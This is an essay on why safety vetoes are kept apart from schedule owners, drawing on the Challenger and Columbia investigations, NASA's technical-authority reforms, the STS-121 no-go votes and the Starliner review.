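# Independent technical authority: keeping safety vetoes out of the hands of schedule owners

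## Why should the person who owns the schedule not own the safety veto?

Independent technical authority means that the people who can stop dangerous work, or excuse it from a safety rule, are not also responsible for finishing it on time. Space agencies, nuclear regulators and aviation authorities all use some version of it. Much of the argument for it comes from accident investigations, and one of the fullest is the investigation of the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986.

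A safety gate is a point that work may not pass until it meets a stated safety condition. The schedule owner is the person or unit responsible for delivering on time and within budget, typically a program manager. A waiver is recorded permission to pass a gate without meeting its condition. Risk acceptance is a named person's decision to proceed with a known danger that nobody has removed. It often accompanies a waiver, but some risks break no rule, and waiving some rules adds hardly any danger. Technical authority is the power to set a program's technical requirements and rule on waivers, held by someone outside that program.

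A manager who owns the schedule and must decide today whether to launch tomorrow has a conflict of interest. If the manager holds the launch, the delay is certain, everyone can see it, and it goes on the manager's own record. Launching will most likely do no harm. An accident is improbable on any one day and hard to quantify, and if it happens, the crew or the public will suffer most of the harm.

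Let *p* be the probability of an accident, *L* the loss it would cause and *D* the cost of the delay that would prevent it. The organization as a whole should wait when *pL* > *D*, but a manager who bears all of the delay and only a fraction *s* of the loss has a personal reason to wait only when *spL* > *D*. In a hypothetical case where *p* is 0.01, *L* is 1,000 and *D* is 5, the expected loss is 10, so waiting is right. A manager who bears a fifth of the loss weighs 2 against 5 and launches, without being reckless or dishonest. Experience then makes things worse, because a successful launch looks like proof that the risk was small, and a delay that prevented an accident looks like any other delay.

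By the same arithmetic, a veto holder who bears none of *D* has a reason to stop whenever *p* is above zero, which it is for every rocket. The schedule owner also tends to know the hardware better than an outsider does. So the case for separation has to rest on open disagreement, not on safety staff being wiser. Two people with different stakes will disagree in front of somebody senior to both, and this brings out facts that one person weighing both sides in private would miss.

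### Challenger: who could stop the launch

Two solid-fuel boosters lifted each Shuttle. The contractor Morton Thiokol built their motors in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. Crews assembled each motor from segments. At each "field joint" between segments, a primary rubber O-ring and a secondary one behind it had to hold back the burning gas. The nozzle joint also had two O-rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, traced the accident, which killed all seven people aboard, to a field joint on the right booster.

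Approval to launch climbed through four levels of management.

| Level | Who held it in January 1986 | Power over the launch |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Joseph Kilminster, a vice president at Thiokol | Certified in writing that the motors were ready |
| III | Lawrence Mulloy, booster project manager at Marshall, under Stanley Reinartz, Marshall's Shuttle projects manager | Endorsed the certificate, imposed and waived launch constraints on the boosters, chose what to pass upward |
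| II | Arnold Aldrich, Shuttle program manager at Johnson Space Center | Received the certificates for every part of the Shuttle |
| I | Jesse Moore, Associate Administrator for Space Flight at headquarters | Chaired the final Flight Readiness Review |

These people were running a program under strain. In 1985 NASA flew nine missions and projected 24 a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission doubted that it could have flown the 15 scheduled for 1986. The commissioners thought that commitments to paying customers "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns." Safety staff are missing from the table because they had no part in the decision. The commissioners noted that the team that ran the countdown had no safety representative.

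In December 1982 Marshall conceded that the secondary O-ring might not seal once the field joint flexed under pressure. It reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, meaning a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle. NASA's rules required a backup, so the joint now needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, an official at Level I, signed one on 28 March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Aldrich and a colleague told investigators that NASA approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead. Weeks denied any connection.

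The launch constraint came two years later. At Marshall, a constraint was an open problem that barred launches until engineers resolved it or showed good reason to think it would not recur on the next flight. In June 1985 Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the primary O-ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, against a predicted maximum of 0.070, and had begun to erode the secondary O-ring. Mulloy and Marshall's problem assessment committee put a constraint on the next flight and all later ones. Mulloy then waived it for every flight after 10 July 1985, six in a row. He told the Rogers Commission "I decided that" when asked who had imposed the constraint, and agreed that lifting it was also his responsibility. He was also responsible for having the boosters ready on launch day.

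Mulloy's reason for waiving was technical. Marshall blamed the failure on a weak leak test that could let a faulty ring pass, and raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch. The stronger test did show that the primary ring could seal, but it also blew holes in the protective putty that gave hot gas a path to the rings. As the test pressure on the nozzle joint went up in two steps, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 percent to 56 percent and then 88 percent. Mulloy accepted that the test caused some of the holes. An outside reviewer might have asked whether the stronger test was adding to the damage, but nobody outside the project had to sign.

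The constraint also did not cover the joint that eventually failed. It applied to the nozzle joint, and Marshall noted no such constraint on the record that tracked field-joint erosion. The astronaut Sally Ride, one of the commissioners, asked Mulloy why the field joint had no constraint. Thinking aloud, he answered that the new and serious problem had been damage to a secondary ring. Ride said that if his analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, it should also be suspect for the field joint. He replied that the weak leak test explained the nozzle failure, and that the field joints were already getting the stronger test.

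NASA's rules required the project to tell Level II about launch constraints. It did not, and neither Aldrich nor Moore knew of the constraint or the waivers. In December 1985 Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem in the tracking system, though engineers were still looking for a fix. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had drafted the request, explained, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986 someone at Marshall entered the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that this was a clerical error and that he had rejected the closure. Whether or not it was an error, Challenger went through its reviews with no recorded waiver because the system no longer listed the constraint.

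### The night before

On 27 January forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. On the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the O-rings were at 53°F and soot got past two primary field-joint rings. Thiokol's engineers warned of the danger that afternoon. After a first call, Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood, advised him to alert Aldrich at Level II. Reinartz later confirmed to the Rogers Commission that he himself had decided not to.

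The main teleconference began at about 8:45 p.m. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, presented the company's recommendation not to launch below 53°F. Mulloy asked Kilminster for his view, and Kilminster said he could not recommend launching either. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's reasoning but would not launch over the contractor's objection, so at that point Thiokol in effect held a veto.

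Mulloy challenged the data. He testified that the launch rules contained no temperature limit for the joint, that Thiokol was in effect writing one on the eve of launch, and that with this limit "we may not be able to launch until next April." His challenge to the data had some merit, because a flight at 75°F had also let gas past its seals, and Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest for delay, admitted he could not quantify his concern.

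Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but Thiokol took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the case again until, by Boisjoly's account, nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided among themselves. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

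Lund explained the change in his testimony. Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, he said, but that evening it was trying to prove that it was not ready: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." The burden of proof had moved to the side that opposed the launch. When a condition is untested and there is little data, the side that has to prove its case will usually lose.

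Half an hour later Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about rough seas in the booster recovery area but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy still maintained before the commissioners that this was proper, since no launch rule forbade the cold, nothing needed a waiver, and Level III had resolved its own issue. (The sociologist Diane Vaughan later based her interpretation of the accident on how far the managers were following their rules.) Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the head of Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection.

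The launch director said that the decision makers would have stopped the Challenger flight if they had known all the facts, and the Rogers Commission thought a launch would then have been "highly unlikely." The testimony is weak evidence because people say such things after an accident. The flight data is better evidence, since it could have looked different to someone who asked for all of it. The night before the launch, managers compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which showed no pattern by temperature. The full record showed damage on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below.

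### Three kinds of independence

Engineering standards distinguish several meanings of "independent." The engineering society IEEE (2005) does so in standard 1012, which covers verification and validation, the work of checking that a product meets its requirements and serves its purpose. The 2005 edition covers software, and the IEEE (2025) edition also covers whole systems and hardware.

Technical independence means that the checkers use their own staff and form their own view of the problem. Checkers who share the developers' assumptions will overlook the errors those assumptions hide. Marshall had some of this independence. Thiokol's analysis predicted that the booster joint would close under pressure. When a 1977 test showed it opening instead, Thiokol did not think the result mattered much. In October 1977, Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable."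 His branch chief sent two memos making the same point, and the Rogers Commission found no reply to either.

Managerial independence means the checkers belong to an organization separate from both development and program management, choose for themselves what to examine, and report without anyone's prior approval. Marshall's safety office lacked this independence because the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw development of the hardware.

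Financial independence means that someone other than the developer controls the checkers' budget. NASA created a new headquarters safety office after Challenger, but a 1990 government audit found that safety offices at the field centers still got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

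An organization can have one kind of independence without the others. In what IEEE calls a "modified" arrangement, the main contractor hires the checkers, who keep their own staff and budget but report to the party they are checking. In an "internal" arrangement, the developer's own employees do the checking, which weakens all three kinds of independence. Those employees know the system, though, and IEEE says organizations use this form when nobody has specified how much independence they need and they value that knowledge more than objectivity. It says regulations generally require all three kinds where failure could kill people.

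Even full independence in this sense only protects a finding, while technical authority adds the power to refuse. IEEE's checkers hand their results to program management, which decides what to do with them. Ray could similarly say that the joint was unacceptable, but he could not make anyone act on it.

### How to take back a veto without abolishing it

An organization can formally keep a safety veto and still get its way, most plainly by overruling the person who holds it. This is also the most honest method if the rules require the decision to go to a more senior person and be put in writing, because a named senior person then owns the risk. Marshall's waivers had a named owner but went no higher than Mulloy, and the Rogers Commission found that no system required all levels of management to consider them.

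A schedule owner can also move the safety threshold. At first neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. When erosion appeared, Thiokol calculated that it could reach 0.090 inches at most and showed in the laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. Managers kept flying on that margin of about five percent, and later tests let them claim a larger one. A commissioner suggested to Mulloy that the criteria for flight had loosened as the damage increased, and Mulloy agreed, at least for the case in which the primary ring had failed. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the commission, called it "a kind of Russian roulette." Each step had some test or calculation behind it, which is why the people involved find this sort of drift hard to notice.

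A safety veto also fails when its holder lacks the staff to look for problems. NASA's Chief Engineer had overall charge of safety and a staff of 20. According to the Rogers Commission, one of them spent a quarter of his time on Shuttle reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. Marshall's safety workforce shrank while the flight rate rose, and nobody there plotted the O-ring trend, which its quality director later said "just jumps off the page." The National Academies similarly warned that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to reduce independent software checks when they should expand them.

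The quietest way to weaken a safety veto is to give it to someone unlikely to use it. Whoever appoints, rates and promotes the veto holder can do this, and the choice won't appear on any waiver form. Nobody had to replace Lund on the night of 27 January. He sat among managers whose company depended on Marshall for the booster contract, and the Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself "in order to accommodate a major customer."

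## How did NASA separate technical authority from program management after Columbia?

In January 2003, the Space Shuttle program was the customer of the NASA safety staff who checked it, much as Marshall had been Thiokol's customer in 1986. On 16 January, 81.7 seconds after Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the leading edge of the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but Shuttle program managers refused. On 1 February, as Columbia returned to Earth, hot gas entered the hole and melted the wing's internal structure. Columbia broke up 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, and all seven astronauts died.

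A foam strike on the orbiter violated the Shuttle's design specifications, but foam from the same spot on the tank had come off on about a tenth of the flights for which there was visible evidence. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had come to treat the damage as a maintenance issue, much as Marshall had come to accept eroded O-rings. Engineers wanted pictures that could have proved the wing was in danger, but they had to make their case without them.

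NASA's headquarters safety office signed the certificate of flight readiness before each launch, but it lacked people who could do their own analysis. Each program "bought" safety services from the field centers, so the program's budget determined how much checking it received. The Shuttle program manager had a safety staff of one. At Johnson Space Center, one official held four safety posts across the center, the program and headquarters. He ran the pre-launch safety review for headquarters and also advised the program manager on safety, so he was reviewing his own work. Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam strike but said very little. Lack of money and lack of independence are hard to separate here, because safety staff with no analysts of their own would have had little to say whoever paid them.

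### Recommendation R7.5-1

The board concluded that the Shuttle program held all authority over schedule, cost, safety, technical requirements and waivers, and that this arrangement provided no effective checks. In recommendation R7.5-1, it proposed moving technical authority to an independent Technical Engineering Authority. It listed the minimum functions the new body must have but did not draw an organization chart.

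The authority would write and maintain the Shuttle's technical standards, and only it could grant waivers to them. Until then the program had applied the standards and also granted its own waivers, accumulating more than 3,000 for its most critical parts. The word "sole" in the board's text matters because, if two offices can grant a waiver, a manager in a hurry will go to the more lenient one.

The authority would also be responsible for hazard analysis, which examines what could fail and how that would affect the rest of the vehicle. By 2001 the program required its contractor Boeing to study hazards only within each subsystem, no longer across the whole Shuttle. Foam strikes were not confined to one subsystem, because the foam came off a tank that Marshall managed and hit an orbiter that Johnson managed. Responsibility for the problem moved between offices, and sometimes no office had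 it. The board wanted one body to run the hazard reports, look for trends at every level and analyze the vehicle as a whole.

Another function was to "decide what is and is not an anomalous event." "In-flight anomaly" was the formal label that put a foam strike into NASA's problem database and led to corrective action. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, foam from the same part of the tank hit one of the boosters. Program managers withheld the label and opened a lower-ranking "action" item instead. The readiness review for the next flight repeated old arguments for flying, and the review for Columbia did not cover the event. After the strike on Columbia, the chair of the team managing the mission looked up those arguments and called them "lousy" in an email. Decisions about anomalies come before decisions about waivers, because a program asks for a waiver only after somebody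 has admitted that something departs from the rules.

The authority would verify launch readiness independently. The existing pre-launch safety review could not do this, partly because the Shuttle program did not recognize the review as a requirement. The authority would also approve the terms for recertifying the Shuttle if NASA wanted to fly it beyond 2010.

Headquarters would fund the new authority directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost." The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* required NASA to prepare a detailed plan for the authority before the next launch and to send Congress yearly progress reports. The authority itself did not have to be in place before that launch. The recommendation did not specify what should happen when the authority and the program disagreed.

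### The warrant holders

NASA first responded with a policy directive, NPD 1240.4, dated July 2005. Under it, the Administrator passed technical authority to the Chief Engineer, who delegated it to individuals called technical warrant holders. Each warrant belonged to a named expert with a record of mature judgment, so nobody could acquire one by taking over a job. The Shuttle had three system warrant holders, for the orbiter, the propulsion systems and ground operations, and the International Space Station had one. Other experts held agency-wide warrants for engineering disciplines. Each warrant holder set the technical requirements in a given area and approved or refused any departure from them, with the help of center engineers called "trusted agents."

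Warrant holders did not report to program managers or draw on program budgets. They and their helpers charged their hours to an "Agency Service Pool." The Chief Engineer set the pool's budget, and a headquarters council approved it. The mission directorates, the headquarters divisions that run NASA's programs, had to fund the pool, but a program manager could not cut off funding for an inconvenient warrant holder.

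A warrant holder's authority equaled a program manager's only on human safety. Program managers kept control of cost and schedule, and either could take a disagreement about safe operation to headquarters. Limiting the veto to human safety addressed the problem of a veto holder who is unaffected by delay, because a warrant holder could not use the veto to win an argument about performance or elegance of design.

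NASA's detailed rules gave warrant holders eighteen duties, some of them weaker than what the board had asked for. The duties on standards and waivers closely matched the board's request. But the board wanted the technical authority to own the hazard analysis, and warrant holders only had to see that others carried it out. The board also wanted the authority to verify flight readiness independently, whereas warrant holders gave the readiness review their position on the requirements in their area. Their duties did not include ruling on anomalies.

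### A simulation of how the warrant system might fail

NASA asked a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to help assess the new system, and the Chief Engineer's warrant program paid for part of the work. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) treated an accident as a failure of control, so their analysis could include a weak review process as well as a faulty part. They started from the hazard the warrant system was meant to prevent, poor decisions that lead to an accident, and derived requirements from it. For example, well-qualified experts must make the safety decisions, and people with technical objections must have a way to raise them. They traced each requirement to whoever at NASA was responsible for it and asked how that part of the system could go wrong. The authority might approve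 something unsafe, refuse something safe, take too long, or make a good decision that others ignore. The analysis produced a list of 250 risks.

To rank the risks, the group built a system-dynamics model, which simulates how quantities such as workload, staff quality, launch rate and risk affect one another over time. It had nine linked submodels, including ones for the warrant system, the aging of the Shuttle, the allocation of safety resources and management's perception of success. The group drew on NASA's implementation plan, accident reports, interviews and Leveson's long experience with the agency. They tested each submodel alone before joining them. For instance, with budget and schedule pressure switched off, the submodel for safety resources had to produce a constant level of resources.

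The modelers then ran the whole model 200 times, randomly varying the warrant system's settings by up to 30 percent above or below a baseline. In more than 75 percent of the runs, the system held risk down for a long time. In the others, its credibility rose, collapsed quickly and never recovered, and serious accidents became frequent. The 75 percent figure depends on the baseline and the 30 percent range, both of which the modelers chose, so it is not an estimate of NASA's chances.

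Even in the good runs, the authority's effectiveness peaked early and then declined because of its own success. When the authority works, little goes wrong, and managers come to see safety as a solved problem. They move people and money to more urgent work. The safety analyses get worse, and the authority becomes less effective because it relies on them for information. The decline leveled off in these runs, and a serious accident or near-accident did not occur until around month 850, about 70 years in, when old hardware produced problems that were difficult to remove.

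In the bad runs, the decline passed a tipping point. Accidents made safety urgent again and money came back, but by then the warrant holders had lost too much standing to use it well. Overwhelmed safety staff issued many waivers to keep the Shuttle flying. Waivers were a poor early warning in the model because they piled up only once risk was already rising fast. The number of problems under investigation was an earlier warning sign. A growing caseload did little harm while staff could work faster, but once it exceeded their capacity, they cut corners, fixes got worse and incidents increased. Dulac and colleagues thought this bottleneck favored spreading technical decisions more widely. They also suggested watching whether the job still attracted NASA's best engineers, who know which assignments carry prestige.

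The analysis also found a weakness that could be seen without simulation. NASA had shielded warrant holders from program pressure but not the trusted agents, who worked for both the projects and the warrant holders. As a result, the independent warrant holders got much of their information from people with a schedule to meet.

The simulation is best read as an explicit argument about how NASA worked. Its tipping points come from feedback loops based on the modelers' beliefs, and the warrant system was too new to provide data that could contradict them. The system never provided much data, because NASA began to dismantle it within about a year.

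### Griffin's three certifications

Michael Griffin became Administrator in April 2005. After the first of two planned return-to-flight missions, he and the Chief Engineer moved technical authority from the warrant system into the existing engineering organization. It now ran from the center directors down the ordinary chain of command in each center's engineering directorate to a chief engineer for each project. The organizations responsible for each discipline now owned its requirements, instead of individuals. The redesign went further than the warrant system by giving the centers' safety offices their own technical authority, with the power to waive safety, reliability and quality requirements and to take disputes to the agency's safety chief. NASA also planned a corps of Technical Fellows, senior experts paid as much as executives, who would take on some of the discipline warrant holders'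 work but hold no technical authority.

Griffin explained his reasoning in two emails to staff in April and May 2006. He argued that a program manager has to meet three sets of requirements and may not change any of them. The law sets the funding, outside commitments such as treaties and contracts set the schedule, and the technical authority sets the requirements for safe operation. Within those limits, the manager can trade off money, content and time. People outside the manager's chain of command check compliance with each set, and the program and technical lines report separately to the Administrator.

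Three certifications precede a flight. The technical authority certifies that the requirements, if met, will make the flight safe. The program manager certifies that the program has met them. The safety organization certifies that the program manager's statement is true. Griffin held that these three independent statements give an Administrator reason for confidence, and that programmatic and institutional requirements come together only in the Administrator's office. He added that engineers could argue against a program's performance decisions but could not make them, and that it would be "a big deal" if the Administrator's office overruled a program on such a decision.

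The scheme improves on a general right to object because each signatory answers a different question and cannot shift responsibility to the others. For example, the design specification forbade foam strikes, so a program that kept having them could not honestly make the second certification. It would have to fix the tank or ask the technical authority for a waiver. But this works only if someone counts the strikes as violations. Columbia's managers had classified them as a maintenance issue, and Griffin's three certifications do not assign anyone outside the program to rule on anomalies.

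The redesign arguably weakened what the board had asked for. The board had wanted an authority with no connection to cost or schedule, but a center depends on the programs that headquarters assigns to it, so its director has a stake in keeping them on course. Engineers in the line organization also judge designs that they or their colleagues have produced, which resembles the "internal" form of checking in the IEEE standard. The MIT group had named the trusted agents' double duty as a flaw, and the new arrangement made it normal practice.

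Griffin's defenders could cite the same study to argue that a handful of warrant holders would have become a bottleneck and that engineers close to the hardware see more problems. The warrant system had also never had all the functions on the board's list, so the redesign did not give up a full version of R7.5-1. But under the warrants, at least some people were responsible only for technical judgment, and after 2006 hardly anyone below headquarters was. That summer, a dispute over a Shuttle launch showed how disagreements would reach the Administrator.

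### The handbook's rules

In March 2007 NASA issued new management requirements for space flight programs that followed its governance handbook, NPD 1000.0 (NASA, 2007). It issued the current edition of the handbook, NPD 1000.0C, in January 2020 and last amended it in December 2023 (NASA, 2020). The cover gives an expiry date of January 2025, which NASA later extended to 30 June 2025. NASA's December 2025 list of interim directives includes a new one on health and medical technical authority but none that replaces the handbook. It is unclear whether NASA renewed the handbook after June 2025 or how much of it survived the 2026 reorganization.

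The handbook divides authority into three kinds. Programmatic authorities are the mission directorates and their program and project managers, who own cost and schedule. Institutional authorities cover functions such as finance, procurement, legal affairs and facilities. Technical authorities cover engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. NASA appoints and funds the technical authorities separately from the programs they oversee.

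| Function | Board's recommendation, 2003 | Warrant system, 2005 | Handbook, as amended in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waivers of technical requirements | The authority alone | The warrant holder for the system or discipline | The technical authority, for requirements in its own baseline |
| Hazard analysis | The authority owns it | Warrant holders ensure that others do it | Technical authorities give an independent view of risk |
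| Ruling on anomalies | The authority | Not among the listed duties | Not among the listed duties |
| Launch readiness | The authority verifies it independently | Warrant holders give their position to the review | The head of the mission directorate approves it |
| Funding | Directly from headquarters | A separate pool, with resources from the mission directorates | Separate from programs and projects |

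The lines of authority now meet at the associate administrator, a lower level than Griffin described. The Administrator delegates engineering and safety authority to the associate administrator, the agency's senior operating official, who delegates it to the Chief Engineer and the safety chief, and they delegate it to the center directors. Health and medical authority passes from the Administrator to the chief medical officer, with no mention of the associate administrator. The associate administrator also oversees the mission directorates and chairs the council that sets and reviews the programs' cost and schedule commitments. The associate administrator therefore has authority over both sides of most disputes and is also responsible for delivery.

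One person can also hold both kinds of authority lower in the organization. Center directors, who hold technical authority, normally make no decisions about a program's cost and schedule, but since the 2023 amendment the handbook has explicitly allowed them to when a mission directorate delegates that power to them. R7.5-1 would not have allowed this.

The technical authorities still have a say in risk acceptance. Before NASA proceeds with a risk to safety or mission success, the relevant technical authorities must formally concur, on the technical merits, that the risk is acceptable. If human safety is at stake, the people taking the risk (or their official spokesperson) and their supervisors must also agree to it. The program or operations manager then accepts the risk and remains responsible for the outcome. A technical authority who refuses to concur can therefore hold up a decision until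 somebody higher rules on it, a power Marshall's engineers did not have over the O-rings. The same part of the handbook commits NASA to increasing its "decision velocity" but does not explain how a technical authority should weigh speed against a doubt.

### Formal dissent

Formal dissent, which NASA called "dissenting opinion" until August 2020, is the procedure for a disagreement that the people involved cannot settle. Anyone on a team who disagrees with a decision can either fully support it anyway or raise a formal dissent on the grounds that the decision is against NASA's interest and important enough for senior managers to review promptly.

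The dissenter must ask explicitly for the procedure; a remark in a meeting does not count. The two sides then write down which facts they agree on, and each sets out its position, reasons and recommendations. They present this jointly to the next level of management in each line of authority involved, which keeps a program manager from summarizing an engineer's objection in the engineer's absence. A dissenter who is dissatisfied with the outcome, or with how managers handled the case, may appeal level by level as far as the Administrator. A center director may ask for a faster hearing at any level. Any authority who overrules a lower one, or rejects a dissent that is still under appeal, must explain why to the dissenter and to the managers above.

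These steps would have closed some of the gaps in the process used on the night before Challenger's launch. An engineer could have forced the question past Reinartz to Aldrich and beyond, and the managers who overruled the engineer would have had to sign an explanation. Boisjoly would still have had to ask for the procedure late at night, against the wishes of his own company's management, and as a contractor's employee he might have doubted that he could use it.

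The procedure sets no deadline for a ruling and does not require work to stop during an appeal, so a launch could happen before the ruling. It also requires a dissent to have a clear and sound rationale and excludes "vague or unyielding opposition." This sensibly guards against obstruction, but early warnings are often vague, as Boisjoly's was. Columbia's engineers could not show that the wing had a hole in it, but they could have filed a dissent against the refusal to take pictures by showing only that nobody knew whether it did.

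## What happened when NASA's technical authorities disagreed with the program?

In May 2006, Griffin was still explaining his redesign of technical authority to NASA's staff. In mid-June, the agency's chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching the Shuttle Discovery, again because of foam. Griffin decided to launch anyway. The mission, STS-121, was the second since the loss of Columbia.

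### The ice-frost ramps

After Columbia, NASA removed the type of foam ramp that had broken off and hit the wing. On the next flight, in July 2005, a one-pound piece broke off another part of the tank, a foam deflector that shielded pipes and a cable tray from the airflow. Wayne Hale, the Shuttle program manager, decided to remove the deflectors as well. Of the remaining foam, engineers worried most about the ice-frost ramps, which cover the 37 metal brackets that hold the pipes and tray in place and keep ice from forming there before launch. A new ramp design failed in wind tunnel tests, according to Harwood (2006), in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*. Managers kept the old design for at least the next few flights.

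The largest recorded piece of foam to come off a ramp weighed about 0.09 pounds, compared with 1.67 pounds for the piece that hit Columbia. But computer models suggested that a piece as heavy as 0.2 pounds could break away, and that it could destroy the orbiter if it came off at the worst moment and hit the worst place.

Bergin's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* quotes at length a more basic complaint from a safety review panel at Marshall. Lockheed Martin, which built the tank, compared foam losses with a limit of 0.08 pounds, a number that described what the manufacturing process normally achieved. The reviewers believed the safe limit was closer to 0.004 pounds, although nobody had finished working it out. A tank could therefore meet all its requirements and still destroy a Shuttle. Lockheed's figures also covered only 11 flights, with 12 ramp losses. Marshall's engineers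 looked at more tanks, calculated a possible loss of almost 0.23 pounds, and expected four losses on the coming flight. Thiokol had made a similar mistake with the O-rings when it based its standard for acceptable damage partly on the damage it had already seen.

NASA rated risks by likelihood and severity. It rated the ramps "probable/catastrophic", meaning that the old design would probably cause the loss of a Shuttle over about 100 flights. NASA planned only about 17 more flights. If "probable" means an even chance over 100 flights, the risk is about 0.7 percent per flight and about 11 percent over 17 flights. Some engineers thought the ramps deserved a slightly lower rating, but the program adopted this one. Discovery would be the first Shuttle to fly with a system that NASA had formally classed as an unacceptable risk.

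Because of the rating, the program could no longer make the decision. O'Connor thought the Administrator could accept a risk of this class but the program could not. The Marshall reviewers also wrote that the flight would need a waiver.

### Two refusals and a launch

Senior managers sign a Certificate of Flight Readiness before each launch, under the printed words "I concur with proceeding with this mission." Scolese and O'Connor both crossed the words out. Scolese wrote instead that he remained "no go based upon potential loss of vehicle" but did not intend to appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station. *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006) also reproduces O'Connor's note, which said that he was no go, that he would not appeal, and that he concurred with proceeding. He later acknowledged that this looked contradictory.

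One reason not to appeal was that lost foam threatened Discovery during reentry rather than ascent. The astronauts could inspect the damage in orbit, try to repair it, or wait on the station for the Shuttle Atlantis, which NASA was preparing as a rescue ship. Both men therefore considered the danger a risk to the vehicle. O'Connor thought everybody in the review accepted the risk to the crew.

The other reason was that the appeal had in effect already happened. Under the rules, a dissent at the flight readiness review would have led to a second review at agency level. But Griffin heard the group discuss the ramps at the first review, the day before they signed, and formally accepted the risk there. "The administrator attended the review, he was the appeal level," O'Connor said. O'Connor was also becoming less worried as the models improved, and thought the ramps were "just barely into the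 unacceptable risk area." He had voted no partly to make sure the decision was made at the top.

The weak point in the plan to shelter the crew was that the rescue shuttle, Atlantis, would fly with the same ramps as Discovery. O'Connor admitted that NASA would have no time to change them and that a rescue launch would be a hard decision. He argued that if Discovery's foam behaved as engineers predicted, they would know enough to justify the second flight. He also argued that an emergency "makes people work harder, think harder," but the teleconference on the night before Challenger's launch does not support that claim.

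Griffin did not believe that the ramps deserved their rating. The administration also planned to retire the Shuttle in 2010, and NASA needed it to finish the space station first. Griffin said openly that he was accepting "programmatic risk" for this purpose, and that after another major accident he would not want to continue the program. Of the two no-go votes, he said, "Advisers advise." *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained* (Kelly, 2006) reports his argument that if NASA stood down whenever somebody objected, it would not need an Administrator. Nobody would be making decisions, he argued, only making sure that no one was unhappy.

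### Did the system work?

Griffin's decision differed from the 1986 Challenger decision in several ways. The engineers' rating stood even though Griffin thought it was wrong, and he accepted the risk as they had rated it. The two men who objected did so in writing on the official form, and within days they were answering reporters' questions. In 1986, the officials at Levels I and II had not known that Thiokol objected. Griffin also had more to lose than Mulloy. In the earlier inequality, his share *s* of the loss was closer to one, because he answered for the delay, the vehicle and the program's future. He was also right that if every specialist can stop a launch, the most cautious one sets the schedule.

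The case against Griffin's decision is that he was also responsible for the schedule. His three certifications were supposed to make funding, schedule and technical requirements equally binding on a program manager, but when schedule and technical requirements conflicted, he kept the retirement date and overrode the technical objection. His argument about unanimity also left out the Columbia board's proposal to give a veto to one independent body rather than to everyone. Under that design, the chief engineer's no-go would have been more than advice.

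Griffin's presence at the review made this worse. It saved a meeting, but it removed a second hearing by someone who had not sat through the program's presentation. By the time Scolese and O'Connor signed, they could only record their disagreement.

By 2006 NASA had largely fixed the problem of objections never reaching the top, but the conflict of interest there remained. STS-121 is a limited test even of that, because neither official claimed that the crew was in unacceptable danger, and the case doesn't show what Griffin would have done if they had. Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely 13 days later. The engineers themselves had rated a safe flight more than 99 percent likely, so the landing did not settle who was right.

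### Starliner

For most of the summer of 2024, technical staff were in a dispute with NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which pays Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the space station. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, had flown twice without a crew, in 2019 and 2022, and thrusters failed on both flights. According to Jared Isaacman, who became NASA Administrator in December 2025, the reviews that followed often stopped before finding the root cause or accepted an "unexplained anomaly". NASA then accepted the risk of thruster problems on the first crewed flight without determining whether the thrusters could withstand the heat they would be exposed to.

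Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched in Starliner in June 2024 for a stay of about eight days at the space station. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time the capsule could not move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA then had to decide whether the two astronauts should come home in Starliner or wait for a SpaceX capsule.

NASA released its 312-page investigation report on 19 February 2026. The investigators interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers. Much of what follows comes from The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026).

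In the five years before the Starliner flight, the program was within six months of a scheduled launch for 41 months, as the date kept slipping a little at a time. Witnesses told the investigators that the program's managers seemed to believe they could succeed only if Starliner flew. Aerospace America reported that NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry crews at times overrode technical concerns. Wanting a second vehicle is sensible, and Isaacman defended the idea at the briefing where he released the report, but this goal meant that problems with Starliner also threatened the managers' own mission.

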